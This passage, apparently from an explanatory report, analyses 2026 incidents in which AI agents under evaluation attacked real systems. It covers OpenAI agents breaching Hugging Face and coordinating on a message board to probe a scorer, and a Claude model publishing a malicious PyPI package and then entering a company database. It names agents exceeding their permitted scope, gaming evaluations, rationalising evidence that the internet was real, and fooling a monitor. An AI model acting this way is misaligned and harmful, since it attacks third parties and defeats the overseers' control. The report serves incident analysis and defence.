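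- One was the flaw behind the image substitution.
- Another, described in MITRE's *CVE-2026-69105* (2026), let outsiders get untrusted packages into the cache.
- The other two, in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66381* (2026) and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65926* (2026), could reveal material that a user had no right to see.

The total of at least 12 is not a count of the flaws agents used in their attacks. The entries credit OpenAI's human researchers by name but don't include how they found each flaw. After the incident, OpenAI also had its models search its critical infrastructure for weaknesses, and that search may have turned up some of the 12. Others were also looking for flaws, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-68756* (2026) credits the discovery of another deserialization flaw to Ben Morris, working with Claude and Anthropic's researchers.

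Both kinds of attack had precedents in Artifactory. JFrog's advisories list an unsafe deserialization flaw from 2022 and a critical flaw from 2024 that could let attackers put false content in the cache. JFrog fixed both, but each flaw concerned particular pieces of code. Artifactory handles more than 20 kinds of package, so programmers can repeat the same mistake in many places.

### What other laboratories have in common with OpenAI

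The safety filters were off at OpenAI, and some other conditions were also unusual. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and agents given these had the most reason to look for another way to succeed. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that came up on the message board. The research model that led the attacks had learned to be exceptionally persistent. JFrog estimates that the whole chain of events took 3 million hours of computing time on graphics processors, which few other organisations could provide.

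Still, the trouble in May started without a hacking test. A spreadsheet and a missing database were enough to lead one agent to attack the server and another to start leaving messages on it. Any laboratory that trains agents on many tasks will probably set some impossible ones by mistake, and developers want agents to be persistent. The agents in May did much less damage than the ones in ExploitGym, but they found the server's weak points and left notes for others.

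Many other organisations use the arrangement that made this possible. At OpenAI, one server supplied packages to many experiments, and its cache kept files after the experiments that produced them had ended. Keeping files makes a cache useful, but it also connects agents that are supposed to be separate. According to Willison, when OpenAI began training its persistent model on 11 June, that model could still read messages from earlier ones. Even if every container had been sealed off from the others, agents could have communicated through the server they all used.

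The shared credential made things worse. A single password for everyone is convenient when thousands of containers start and stop every day, but this one let agents write to the server as well as download public software. Nobody could tell from the credential alone which agent had used it, and revoking it would have interrupted every experiment that relied on it. A separate read-only credential for each experiment would have avoided these problems. It would not have prevented the July attacks, which came after OpenAI had withdrawn the shared credential from new experiments.

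Names are harder to give up because they are easy to remember and can stand for the latest version. But a machine that requests an image by name usually cannot detect whether the server has stored something else under that name. It could instead request the image by a fingerprint calculated from its contents and reject anything that doesn't match, which is equivalent to pinning a model to an exact commit. This would have defeated the image substitution, as long as the agents could not also change the list of fingerprints. It would not have helped with the gem, because that attack targeted the server itself.

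Attackers unconnected to AI research also target package servers. NetSPI, a security company, found flaws in Artifactory that let outsiders retrieve any stored artifact without logging in. In late August, JFrog fixed a more serious flaw that could make an outsider an administrator under the default settings. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cites reports that attackers were exploiting it. At most companies, such attackers must first reach the server from outside, but a laboratory that runs agents in sandboxes gives the agents access to it from the start.

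## How did a package published by Claude get into a security company's scanner?

Package servers get much of their software from public indexes. The main one for Python is PyPI, where anyone with an account can publish a package. On Saturday 18 July 2026, a week after the attack on Hugging Face, an AI agent taking a security test published a malicious package there. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that let the agent into a security company's live database.

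### An exercise connected to the real internet

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran it in an environment built by Irregular, a company that makes such tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

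Among the exercise's files, the model found setup instructions for the fictional company's developers. They called for a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name so that the company's computers would install it. Such instructions are safe only if someone trustworthy has already registered the package name.

The model settled on this plan within its first 70 actions and published the package after about 1,400. In a second report, on 9 September, Anthropic concluded that the model had explained away strong evidence that it was using the real internet.

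In September, Anthropic wrote that all 15 systems probably belonged to security companies that install new packages on purpose to check them for malware. The first report had described the systems only as real and identified one as a security company's scanner, so a reader could easily have assumed that the other 14 belonged to ordinary programmers. The package therefore seems to have done less harm than the first report suggested, though it still got credentials from one of the companies.

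When Claude published the package, it didn't know this company existed. It mistook the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise, used the leaked credentials to enter the company's database, and was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

Anthropic has not named the company. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic Incident* that StepSecurity, which also scans Python packages, asked whether it was the victim, and that Anthropic confirmed in writing that it was not.

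### What PyPI's public records add

In its first report, Anthropic didn't name the package or say when the model had published it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) therefore uses 30 July, the day Anthropic made the incident public, as the incident date.

Someone using the name Boyd worked out that the package was probably `mlflow-ui`, which sounds like an add-on to MLflow, a popular tool for tracking machine learning experiments. A journalist then checked this against public records. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) reports that a user created the project on 18 July, that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes of publication, and that pip, the standard Python installer, downloaded it 19 times that day. The public malware record *MAL-2026-10779* (OSV, 2026) now attributes the package to Anthropic's agent.

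The 19 downloads could have come from 15 systems, because the model published three versions and a scanner may have fetched more than one. It is less clear how long the package was online. Anthropic first wrote roughly an hour, then about 90 minutes, and a day later corrected this to less than an hour. The figure of 18 minutes is probably the best, since it comes from the index's own log. If it is right, the scanners downloaded the package almost as soon as it appeared.

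### Why scanners install packages

A scanner can check a package by reading its code without running it, much as Hugging Face's pickle check does. This is quick and fairly safe, but an attacker can disguise the code or have the package download the harmful part later. To catch such packages, a scanner can install them on a dedicated computer and record the files they open, the programs they start and the addresses they contact. Security researchers call this detonation. Sharma writes that StepSecurity uses it alongside code analysis.

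Installing many Python packages involves little more than copying files. Other packages arrive as source code with a setup script, which the installer runs to build the package. A package partly written in C, for example, may have to be compiled for the computer it will run on. But the script can do anything the person or program installing the package is allowed to do. The package may also require other packages, which can have setup scripts of their own.

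Code can also run after installation, because Python executes a package's top-level code when a program imports it, even if the program never calls any of the package's functions. Sharma notes that npm and RubyGems, the main indexes for JavaScript and Ruby, also distribute packages that can run code in these ways.

A scanner that installs packages therefore runs strangers' code by design. Hugging Face had not intended its worker to follow a reference in an HDF5 file, and could fix that behavior. The scanner in July was working as intended, so its safety depended entirely on what the code could reach once it was running.

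### Why a scanner is worth attacking

A scanner, like a worker on a hub, usually needs credentials to collect jobs and store results. If an operator keeps those credentials in the environment where the package runs, the package can read them.

In July, Anthropic said it believed the company's scanner had treated PyPI packages as safe to install. The September report describes all 15 systems as installing packages in sandboxes. Both descriptions can be true, because a sandbox protects only what is outside it. Hugging Face made a similar mistake by running its safetensors converter in a sandbox that also held the official bot's access token.

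Network access is harder to remove because a scanner with no outside connection can't observe where a malicious package would send stolen data, and some malware does nothing if it can't contact its owner. Operators therefore have a reason to allow some traffic, but that traffic can carry stolen data out unless something blocks or imitates the destination. A package that finds a password on a scanner with open network access can send it out within seconds.

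An attacker who targets scanners also doesn't need to attract victims. Whoever uploaded the fake Privacy Filter to Hugging Face had to make people trust it first. `mlflow-ui` had no users and no reputation, but scanners installed it because it was new. Anyone who wants to run code inside several security companies could publish a new package in the same way, and unlike Claude, they would know whose computers they were reaching.

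Fourteen of the 15 systems apparently ran the package without giving the model anything it could use. Most of the companies running them had probably prepared for hostile code. One failure in 15 is still a poor result for businesses that run malware every day, although one package is too small a test to give a reliable failure rate.

### How PyPI removed the package

According to Anthropic, PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. People seem to have been involved too, since Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), an Austrian newspaper article, credits a security expert in Vienna with discovering the package and warning others.

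The two accounts are compatible, because PyPI's automatic quarantine can depend on reports from people. In its account of two earlier attacks, PyPI (2026) explains that reports from a pool of trusted reporters carry extra weight and can trigger a quarantine without waiting for an administrator. The warning from Vienna may have been such a report.

PyPI's system and the scanner that leaked its credentials were both automated defences against malware, but they exposed their owners to very different risks. PyPI could block the package without installing it, by acting on what others had found. The scanners ran the code, which is risky but is part of how people find malware on the index. If every security company stopped installing unknown packages, PyPI would probably receive fewer warnings, and receive them later.

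Quarantine happens after publication, so some systems can always install a malicious package before anyone reports it. The delay affects few people other than those running scanners if the package is unknown, but it can affect far more if the package is popular. By Hakan's count, the genuine MLflow package was downloaded 778,243 times on the same day, an average of nearly 10,000 every 18 minutes.

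PyPI's report gives a worse example. LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models, is installed about 15 to 20 million times a week. After attackers published a malicious version, it took 1 hour and 19 minutes for someone to report it and another 1 hour and 12 minutes for PyPI to quarantine it. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations were fetching the latest version instead of a specific one. At the usual rate of around 1,700 installations a minute, more than 100,000 would have received the malicious version.

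Quarantine also can't retrieve anything that has already leaked. The owner of a stolen credential can't revoke it until they learn of the theft. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, nine days after the package appeared. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed that a model had broken in.

### How this differed from the Hugging Face attack

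About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and they shared credentials and discoveries on a message board. The PyPI incident involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no sign that it had tried to coordinate with others. The runs in the incidents Anthropic investigated involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so one agent can do this kind of harm in a day or two.

The agent also needed less technical skill than the agents at Hugging Face, which had to discover that a preview could return the server's own files and that a configuration could run as a template. Anthropic reports that its models used only basic techniques in the incidents it described in July. The agent didn't need a flaw in PyPI, because PyPI's purpose is to accept packages from strangers and distribute them. There was therefore nothing in PyPI for a software update to fix, unless PyPI began checking packages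 before publishing them or let fewer people publish. The security company made the mistake that mattered by giving a stranger's code access to working credentials.

The choice of PyPI also changed who was at risk. A malicious dataset on a model hub threatens the hub and people who work with machine learning, but PyPI supplies packages to almost everyone who programs in Python, so the victim didn't need to have anything to do with AI. AI laboratories also depend on PyPI, often through package servers like OpenAI's.

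Still, the two attacks first succeeded in much the same way. An agent uploaded a file, and an unsupervised machine opened it and leaked credentials. At Hugging Face this took three minutes. On PyPI, the scanners had only 18 minutes to download the package, if the index's log is accurate.

### Anthropic's search for more incidents

Anthropic might not have found the incident without OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. It found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day, it had identified three incidents across six runs.

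Of the three incidents, only the one with the PyPI package involved an upload. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name and attacked it in four runs. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems.

The search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed some. In August, Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR, the organisation that also investigated OpenAI's agents, when it noticed a further set of runs with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which nobody at Anthropic had noticed for about seven months. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command to do so didn't work. It then gained administrator access to a stranger's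 machine.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first pass selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that had signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others that were at least as serious.

The scan found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a small number to test it on. The reviewer was also a Claude model, and such reviewers can accept another model's excuses. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitoring systems on the PyPI transcript, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated. With the model's reasoning removed, the system flagged about half. The large scan caught this incident, so it was evidently better than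 that monitor, but it could have missed milder cases with similar excuses.

Anthropic's search also couldn't cover tests that other organisations had run. In July, Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). Anthropic has since assessed that case too and called the model's behaviour severe.

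METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. Anthropic promised METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October Anthropic also gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its employees, for safety reviews.

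Anthropic has published the 1,022-page transcript of the PyPI run, so outsiders can check much of its account of that incident. Until METR reports its findings, the public has to rely on Anthropic's word for the other three incidents and for the claim that there were no more.

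## What do capable agents add to an old weakness?

Programmers already knew about every kind of flaw involved in the three incidents. A skilled person with a Hugging Face account could have uploaded the same HDF5 file, and publishing a malicious Python package takes no special talent. Security researchers therefore disagree about how much it matters that AI agents did these things.

### Ordinary flaws or a new kind of attacker

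Several researchers quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* mainly blame the defenders. Kyle Ryan, of the security startup Pensar, called the July attack "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". He also called the agents "insanely noisy", which suggests that a careful human attacker would have been harder to catch. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said "the front door was left open" on the outside accounts the agents had used. That criticism is fair for accounts whose credentials were public, but it fits Hugging Face's dataset viewer less well, because the agents had to discover two flaws there that the company didn't know about.

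Others think agents do change the risk. *The Hugging Face Incident Changes the Vulnerability Equation*, by Ilkka Turunen, an executive at the software security company Sonatype, argues that models can now combine flaws that each look minor. The tokens in public files and the unsecured application on Modal fit this argument, since neither gave access to Hugging Face's servers, but the agents used both to get there. The template injection at Hugging Face is a poor example because it was serious by itself.

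OpenAI argues that companies should stop assuming a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. OpenAI benefits from a reputation for powerful models, but the evidence for this claim is strong, since its agents spent more than two days inside Hugging Face's systems without anyone directing them.

The two views can be reconciled. Shea-Blymyer also said that such holes are now so easy to find that "an AI system can accidentally discover them". If he is right, the same ordinary flaw is more dangerous than before because an attacker will find it sooner. How much sooner depends on how skilled the agents are, how many of them try, and why.

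### How well agents attack software

The best public measure of their skill is *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark OpenAI's agents were taking in July. It contains 898 real flaws: 520 mostly in ordinary programs such as the video software FFmpeg, 185 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the core of Linux. For each flaw, an agent gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. That input often does little more than crash the program, and the agent has two hours to turn it into an attack that runs unauthorised code and retrieves the secret text. A second agent reads the record and checks that the attack used the assigned flaw and not an easier one.

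Wang and colleagues first switched off the programs' standard defences, such as storing data at random addresses so that an attacker can't predict where it is. They then repeated the solved tasks with the defences on. These were the results in May 2026:

| Model | Solved with the assigned flaw | Secret retrieved by any route | Still solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
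| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Even the best model failed at more than 80% of the tasks, and the standard defences stopped most of the attacks that had worked. But the attacks were cheap. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task, or about $31,000 for the whole benchmark. It succeeded 120 times, so each working attack cost roughly $260, including the cost of the failures.

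The two-hour limit also reduced the number of tasks the best model solved. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first 30 minutes.

As Willison (2026) stresses in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the benchmark supplies the flaws. The agents at Hugging Face had to find their own, but the benchmark still offers some evidence about how agents find flaws. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret 90 times through a flaw other than the assigned one, and Mythos Preview did so 69 times. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. In a few cases it decided the assigned flaw was useless and went looking for another. Some of these flaws may have been public knowledge, because the programs were old versions.

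Scores have risen quickly since May. The security vendor Penligent cites OpenAI's figure of 33.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 303 tasks. OpenAI gave that model longer runs, so the figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 120 tasks. OpenAI's incident report implies a larger rise. Only 198 tasks were still unsolved, so models must have solved the other 700 at least once, compared with 239 across all the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

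More attempts explain part of that increase, and looser scoring probably explains another part. According to METR, the benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks, or about 270 to 360, can't be solved with the assigned flaw. If so, models must have reached the answer another way in at least 70 of the 700.

Other tests support this. The research group Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws, which older benchmarks could hardly show because models were already scoring close to the maximum. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, tested how well OpenAI's newer model could attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaw and no suggested route. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than the comparison model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

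Human experts may therefore still have an advantage against the hardest targets, but services that process uploads may not be among them. Most ExploitGym tasks require an agent to predict how a program arranges its memory, which is easy to get wrong. For the HDF5 reference and the template injection, the agent only had to work out what a server would do with an unusual but valid file. The benchmark scores could understate how well agents can attack such services.

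### The arithmetic of many attempts

The 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to a passage that skybrian quotes. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds for almost 108 hours. On Saturday, the busiest day, the average was one every 11 seconds. One person could keep up the overall pace for an hour or so, and a team working in shifts could keep it up for days. There were about 700 agents, so each averaged about 25 recorded actions. The record is incomplete, but the agents' advantage seems to have come more from numbers and endurance than from individual speed.

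An article from DeepLearning.AI, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, cites a Bloomberg report that the work took hours and would have taken a skilled human weeks. The comparison is plausible, but it is an estimate because nobody has timed a person on the same task.

Numbers matter most when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. Suppose that an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way into a server, and that 700 agents try independently. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 700 times, which is about 0.50. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

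1 − 0.999^700 ≈ 0.50.

An operator who tested the server with one agent would almost certainly see that agent fail to get in, but the whole group would succeed about half the time.

However, real attempts aren't independent. About 95% of the agents in the July attack ran on the same model, so if one of them missed an idea, most of the others probably would too. They were also attacking the same server, and if it had no flaw they were capable of exploiting, the 700th attempt would have had no better chance than the first.

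Suppose instead that one server in ten has a flaw that each agent has a 1% chance of finding, and that the other nine have none. A single agent's chance of breaking into a random server is still one in a thousand. But 700 agents will almost certainly break into a flawed server and never into the others, so their chance against a random server is about 10%, not 50%. The average risk to operators is therefore lower than in the first case, although whoever runs the flawed server faces a higher one.

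### One discovery, hundreds of attackers

Communication helps attackers by letting each agent build on what others have found. Only one of the 700 agents had to discover the HDF5 flaw, because the rest could read about it on the message board.

According to METR's reconstruction, the first agent reported that its file had worked, and a second then repeated the attack and posted instructions. A third dropped its own project, raised an alert and set up a place on the board for organising the work. Hundreds more joined during the day. Many specialised in one part of the attack, and a few assigned work to the rest.

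An agent's work could also continue after its own run ended. The agent that started the board was running out of its computing allowance when another agent with the same task appeared, with far more left. The first agent sent its notes to the second, which went on to organise hundreds of others. METR estimates that the second agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that METR could trace to it.

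METR believes the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even in a much longer run, often because some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

The agents were not well organised, though. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally posted under someone else's name and set off an unintended action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically.

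OpenAI had partly trained its models to behave like this. The models learn to divide work among several agents using an official tool, and OpenAI believes they generalised from this to unofficial channels. In one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, had risen sharply.

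Cooperation made the July attack larger and faster, but an agent can do serious harm without it. The Claude model that published the package on PyPI worked alone.

### What the agents were after

In its first statement, OpenAI said that the models had looked for secret information to help them cheat on the evaluation. METR and Redwood Research argue instead that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. They base this explanation on the information the agents already had.

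Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the secret text that served as the answer to any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the second agent that checks how each attack worked, and they expected this agent to reject answers obtained improperly. They hoped Hugging Face held records or code showing how the check worked. METR's understanding is that OpenAI didn't use such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had calculated.

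METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most new agents joined. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and the categories overlap, since a record of another attempt could show both the solution and how the test scored it. But a search for answers doesn't easily explain why agents that already had them kept going, so METR's account is more convincing.

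METR investigator Ajeya Cotra compares the agents to students who steal an answer key and then try to swap the surveillance footage that could expose them. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she also calls relying only on securing the test environment a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months.

The agents seem to have started the search because some of their tasks were impossible. Unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark, but each was about 47 times as likely as a solved task to come up on the message board. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond its instructions, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

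An impossible task isn't enough by itself to make an agent use the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and if it spread the tasks evenly, at least 4,000 of them had an unsolved one, but only about 1,200 used the board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part the longer it let them reason, and that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the setup to copy the original and was rewarded. Such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack.

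The agents often recognised that they were doing something wrong, but this rarely stopped them. METR found one that refused to join the attack. Another considered emailing the owner of a restricted dataset and asked the board for permission, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access. Across about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, but none did so.

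### Why Mythos 5 kept going

In July, Anthropic described its incidents, including the one in which a Claude model published the malicious package, as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it blamed the models as well. Anthropic now thinks that Mythos 5, which published the package, interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify continuing and was reckless about the harm this could do.

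To test this, Anthropic took the responses that Mythos 5 had received from outside systems and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies identified 79% of the responses as signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly identified only about 1% as such in the original run. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but didn't once it had a plan to protect.

Anthropic then replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the package. Stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the model was connected to a live system on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

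Instructions also lost much of their effect quickly. A reminder to stay within its task stopped the model in 90% of replays when Anthropic inserted it immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

Anthropic's other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorized. In replays, a notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced how often the model went ahead from about 69% to 23%, and in most of the remaining cases it only read data. The unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, then looked for others. When Anthropic replayed that moment with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time. This is hopeful because test designers can always provide a way to give up, even though they will probably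 never find every impossible task in advance.

### What the replications can show

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents to see how often its models would misbehave. In one, a security exercise had no solution within the permitted targets. In another, an agent couldn't finish an ordinary programming task without testing the limits of its sandbox. The third was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, with a message board and a malicious dataset.

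| Model | Severely harmful act in the exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The newest models did much better than Mythos 5. But in the security exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6, which is several versions older, so the results look more like a recovery from one unusually bad model than steady progress. The improvement is clearer in the sandbox test.

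The simulated attack on Hugging Face gives the best evidence about what causes such attacks. None of the eight released models Anthropic tested carried it out, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic had made the flaws easy to exploit, so the models differed in willingness rather than skill. This fits OpenAI's finding that its model had earned rewards for cheating.

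The percentages are less reliable. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates above those of an ordinary test. When the models wrote that everything was simulated, they were also right, and the newest ones did severe harm only after writing this. A model that behaves recklessly when it correctly believes it is in a simulation might be more careful in reality. One reason not to count on this is that Mythos 5 also concluded that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet.

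An attack rate of 0% in testing can also be misleading when so many agents run at once. If one agent in a thousand would attack, there is about a 90% chance that a test of 100 runs will include no attacks. Among 20,000 agents, about 20 would attack.

OpenAI ran a similar experiment after its incident. It measured how often a model attacks outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, first with the bare instructions used for research and then with the software and standing instructions of its products. In preliminary results, the product settings could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI hasn't published the starting rate, so we can't tell how many agents would still attack. If 5% attacked under test conditions, a 100-fold reduction would leave 0.05%. That would be a large improvement for someone running one agent, but about 10 out of 20,000 agents would still attack, and one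 agent was enough to exploit the first flaw at Hugging Face.

Filters that block dangerous requests make an even larger difference. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped the agent before its first action in 88.2% of tasks, and the agent made no progress towards an attack in the rest. All three incidents happened with such filters off. The critic Gary Marcus therefore calls OpenAI's case "kind of an upper bound" and adds, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, that guardrails might have prevented it.

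He is probably right about people who use the public products. But laboratories switch the filters off to measure how dangerous their models are, including the newest ones. The July attack is an example of what normal testing can do to companies whose systems those models can reach, and the next model may be more capable.

### When a person gives the orders

In all three incidents, agents did something nobody had asked for. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* against confusing what the models did with what the surrounding system permitted. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, but people there did choose the test, let some agents run for days and switch off the filters.

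A criminal or a government could choose it deliberately. OpenAI forecasts that attackers will adopt groups of cooperating agents and considers this a credible near-term threat, but none of the three incidents is an example. The nearest case on a model hub may be one described by ThreatRoundup, in which an AI agent uploaded malicious repositories to Hugging Face. A person was probably behind that agent, since malware usually serves somebody's purposes. The attack targeted people who download models rather than the hub's own servers.

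There is better evidence that agents can do such work on request. In every ExploitGym task, the agent is told to attack a program, so the results measure what agents can do when asked more directly than what they do unasked. People also direct agents for defence, as Ben Morris did when he found a flaw in Artifactory with Claude. The same skills would help someone who wanted to exploit such flaws instead of reporting them.

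A person directing agents would face obstacles that OpenAI's agents didn't. The leading companies filter requests for attacks, and few attackers could pay for tens of thousands of long runs. An attacker can avoid the filters by running an open model on their own hardware. Hugging Face ran the Chinese model GLM 5.2 this way to investigate the break-in after commercial models refused to help. But GLM-5.1, from the same developer, solved only four ExploitGym tasks in May, so avoiding the filters at that time meant using a much less capable model.

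But a person directing the agents could also correct some of their weaknesses. In July, hundreds of agents chased information about a check that didn't exist. An attacker with a clear aim could have sent them straight for credentials or popular models. Nico Waisman, the security chief of XBOW, told reporters that the agents at Hugging Face had no reason to be quiet because "Nobody asked it to be." An attacker who wanted to stay inside a company's systems for months would instruct the agents to avoid detection.

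## Which defences would have stopped these attacks?

An attacker who tells agents to keep quiet still needs a server to open a file, and the server's owner decides what that file can do. The owner can refuse the file's format, limit the parser, isolate the worker, restrict its credentials and check a package before running it. If these defences fail, someone has to notice the attack and stop it.

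### Accept only data

A hub could accept CSV, JSON and Parquet files and refuse to process any format that can do more than hold values. People who insist on safetensors already follow this rule for model weights, and Hugging Face moved towards it for datasets when it dropped support for loading scripts.

The rule would have stopped both of the main attacks on Hugging Face's workers in July 2026, but only if the company had applied it to a file's contents as well as its type. Many programmers would have counted both files as data, because HDF5 files mostly hold numbers and the configuration that ran an agent's command looked like a list of settings. A strict service would check that a file refers to nothing outside the upload and would never treat its text as a template.

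Requiring self-contained files would make uploading harder for people with unusual data. A laboratory that has spread terabytes of measurements over several disks would have to copy them into such files first. Alternatively, the hub could store these datasets without previews, and visitors could still download them.

Memory errors, such as the one that leaked part of a worker's memory in July, can still occur under this defence because a parser can make them while reading plain numbers. The defence also can't cover Python packages or container images, which people share because they contain programs. A package server could still apply it to the description inside a package, which might have stopped the Ruby gem that gave agents control of OpenAI's server.

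### Permit a short list of operations

Some files have to do more than hold values, but the programs that read them can allow only certain operations. PickleBall does this for pickles, and Jinja's sandbox does it for templates. The sandbox would probably have blocked the function call that let an agent run commands at Hugging Face. Similarly, an HDF5 reader can be built to take numbers from the uploaded file and be unable to open any other. The operating system can enforce the same limit, which still works if programmers forget one of the ways an HDF5 file can point to other files, as Keras's programmers did.

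The restriction has to cover the whole file and take effect before the parser does anything. A short list of permitted objects might have stopped the gem, but only if Artifactory had also applied the list to nested objects, which is where the flaw was, according to OpenAI's technical report.

These lists have the same drawbacks as PickleBall's. A scanner that installs packages can hardly use a short list, because ordinary installation scripts open files, start programs and contact other computers.

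### Give the worker nothing to steal

Another approach is to assume that an attacker will eventually run code on a worker and to make sure the worker holds nothing useful to them.

To process the student's restaurant reviews, one program fetches the CSV file and passes it to a worker in a newly started virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The worker, which has no passwords or network connection, converts the file to a table and passes it back. The first program checks that the result is a table of a sensible size and saves it. It then deletes the virtual machine, and the next dataset gets a new one.

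On a worker like this, the agents' HDF5 file would have returned settings without credentials, and the template injection would have run a command on a machine that couldn't contact anything.

Blocking the workers' access to everything except Hugging Face would not have been enough. OpenAI reports that the agents controlled the workers through a public dataset on Hugging Face itself, where they left commands and collected results. This is a good reason to have a separate program fetch what the workers need.

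The extra computing is affordable. If starting a clean virtual machine takes two seconds and a hub runs 100,000 jobs a day, the startups add about 56 hours of machine time a day, which two or three more machines could supply. The engineers' time needed to rebuild the pipeline around this design would probably be a far larger expense.

The same arrangement would have protected the security company whose scanner installed Claude's package. Even if the scanner had kept its network access, the package would have found no working credentials to send out.

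OpenAI's package server is harder still to protect this way. It has to fetch files from outside and keep them, so it can't be offline or disposable. OpenAI could instead move the riskiest step, reading a new package, into a disposable worker. With that setup, the gem's code would have run on a machine without the key that signs administrator tokens.

Virtual machines have flaws too. In October, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The headings of its *Securing our frontier model training environment* list ways to escape hardened virtual machines among the findings. Isolation therefore works best when the worker also has no access to anything worth stealing.

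### Separate credentials that expire quickly

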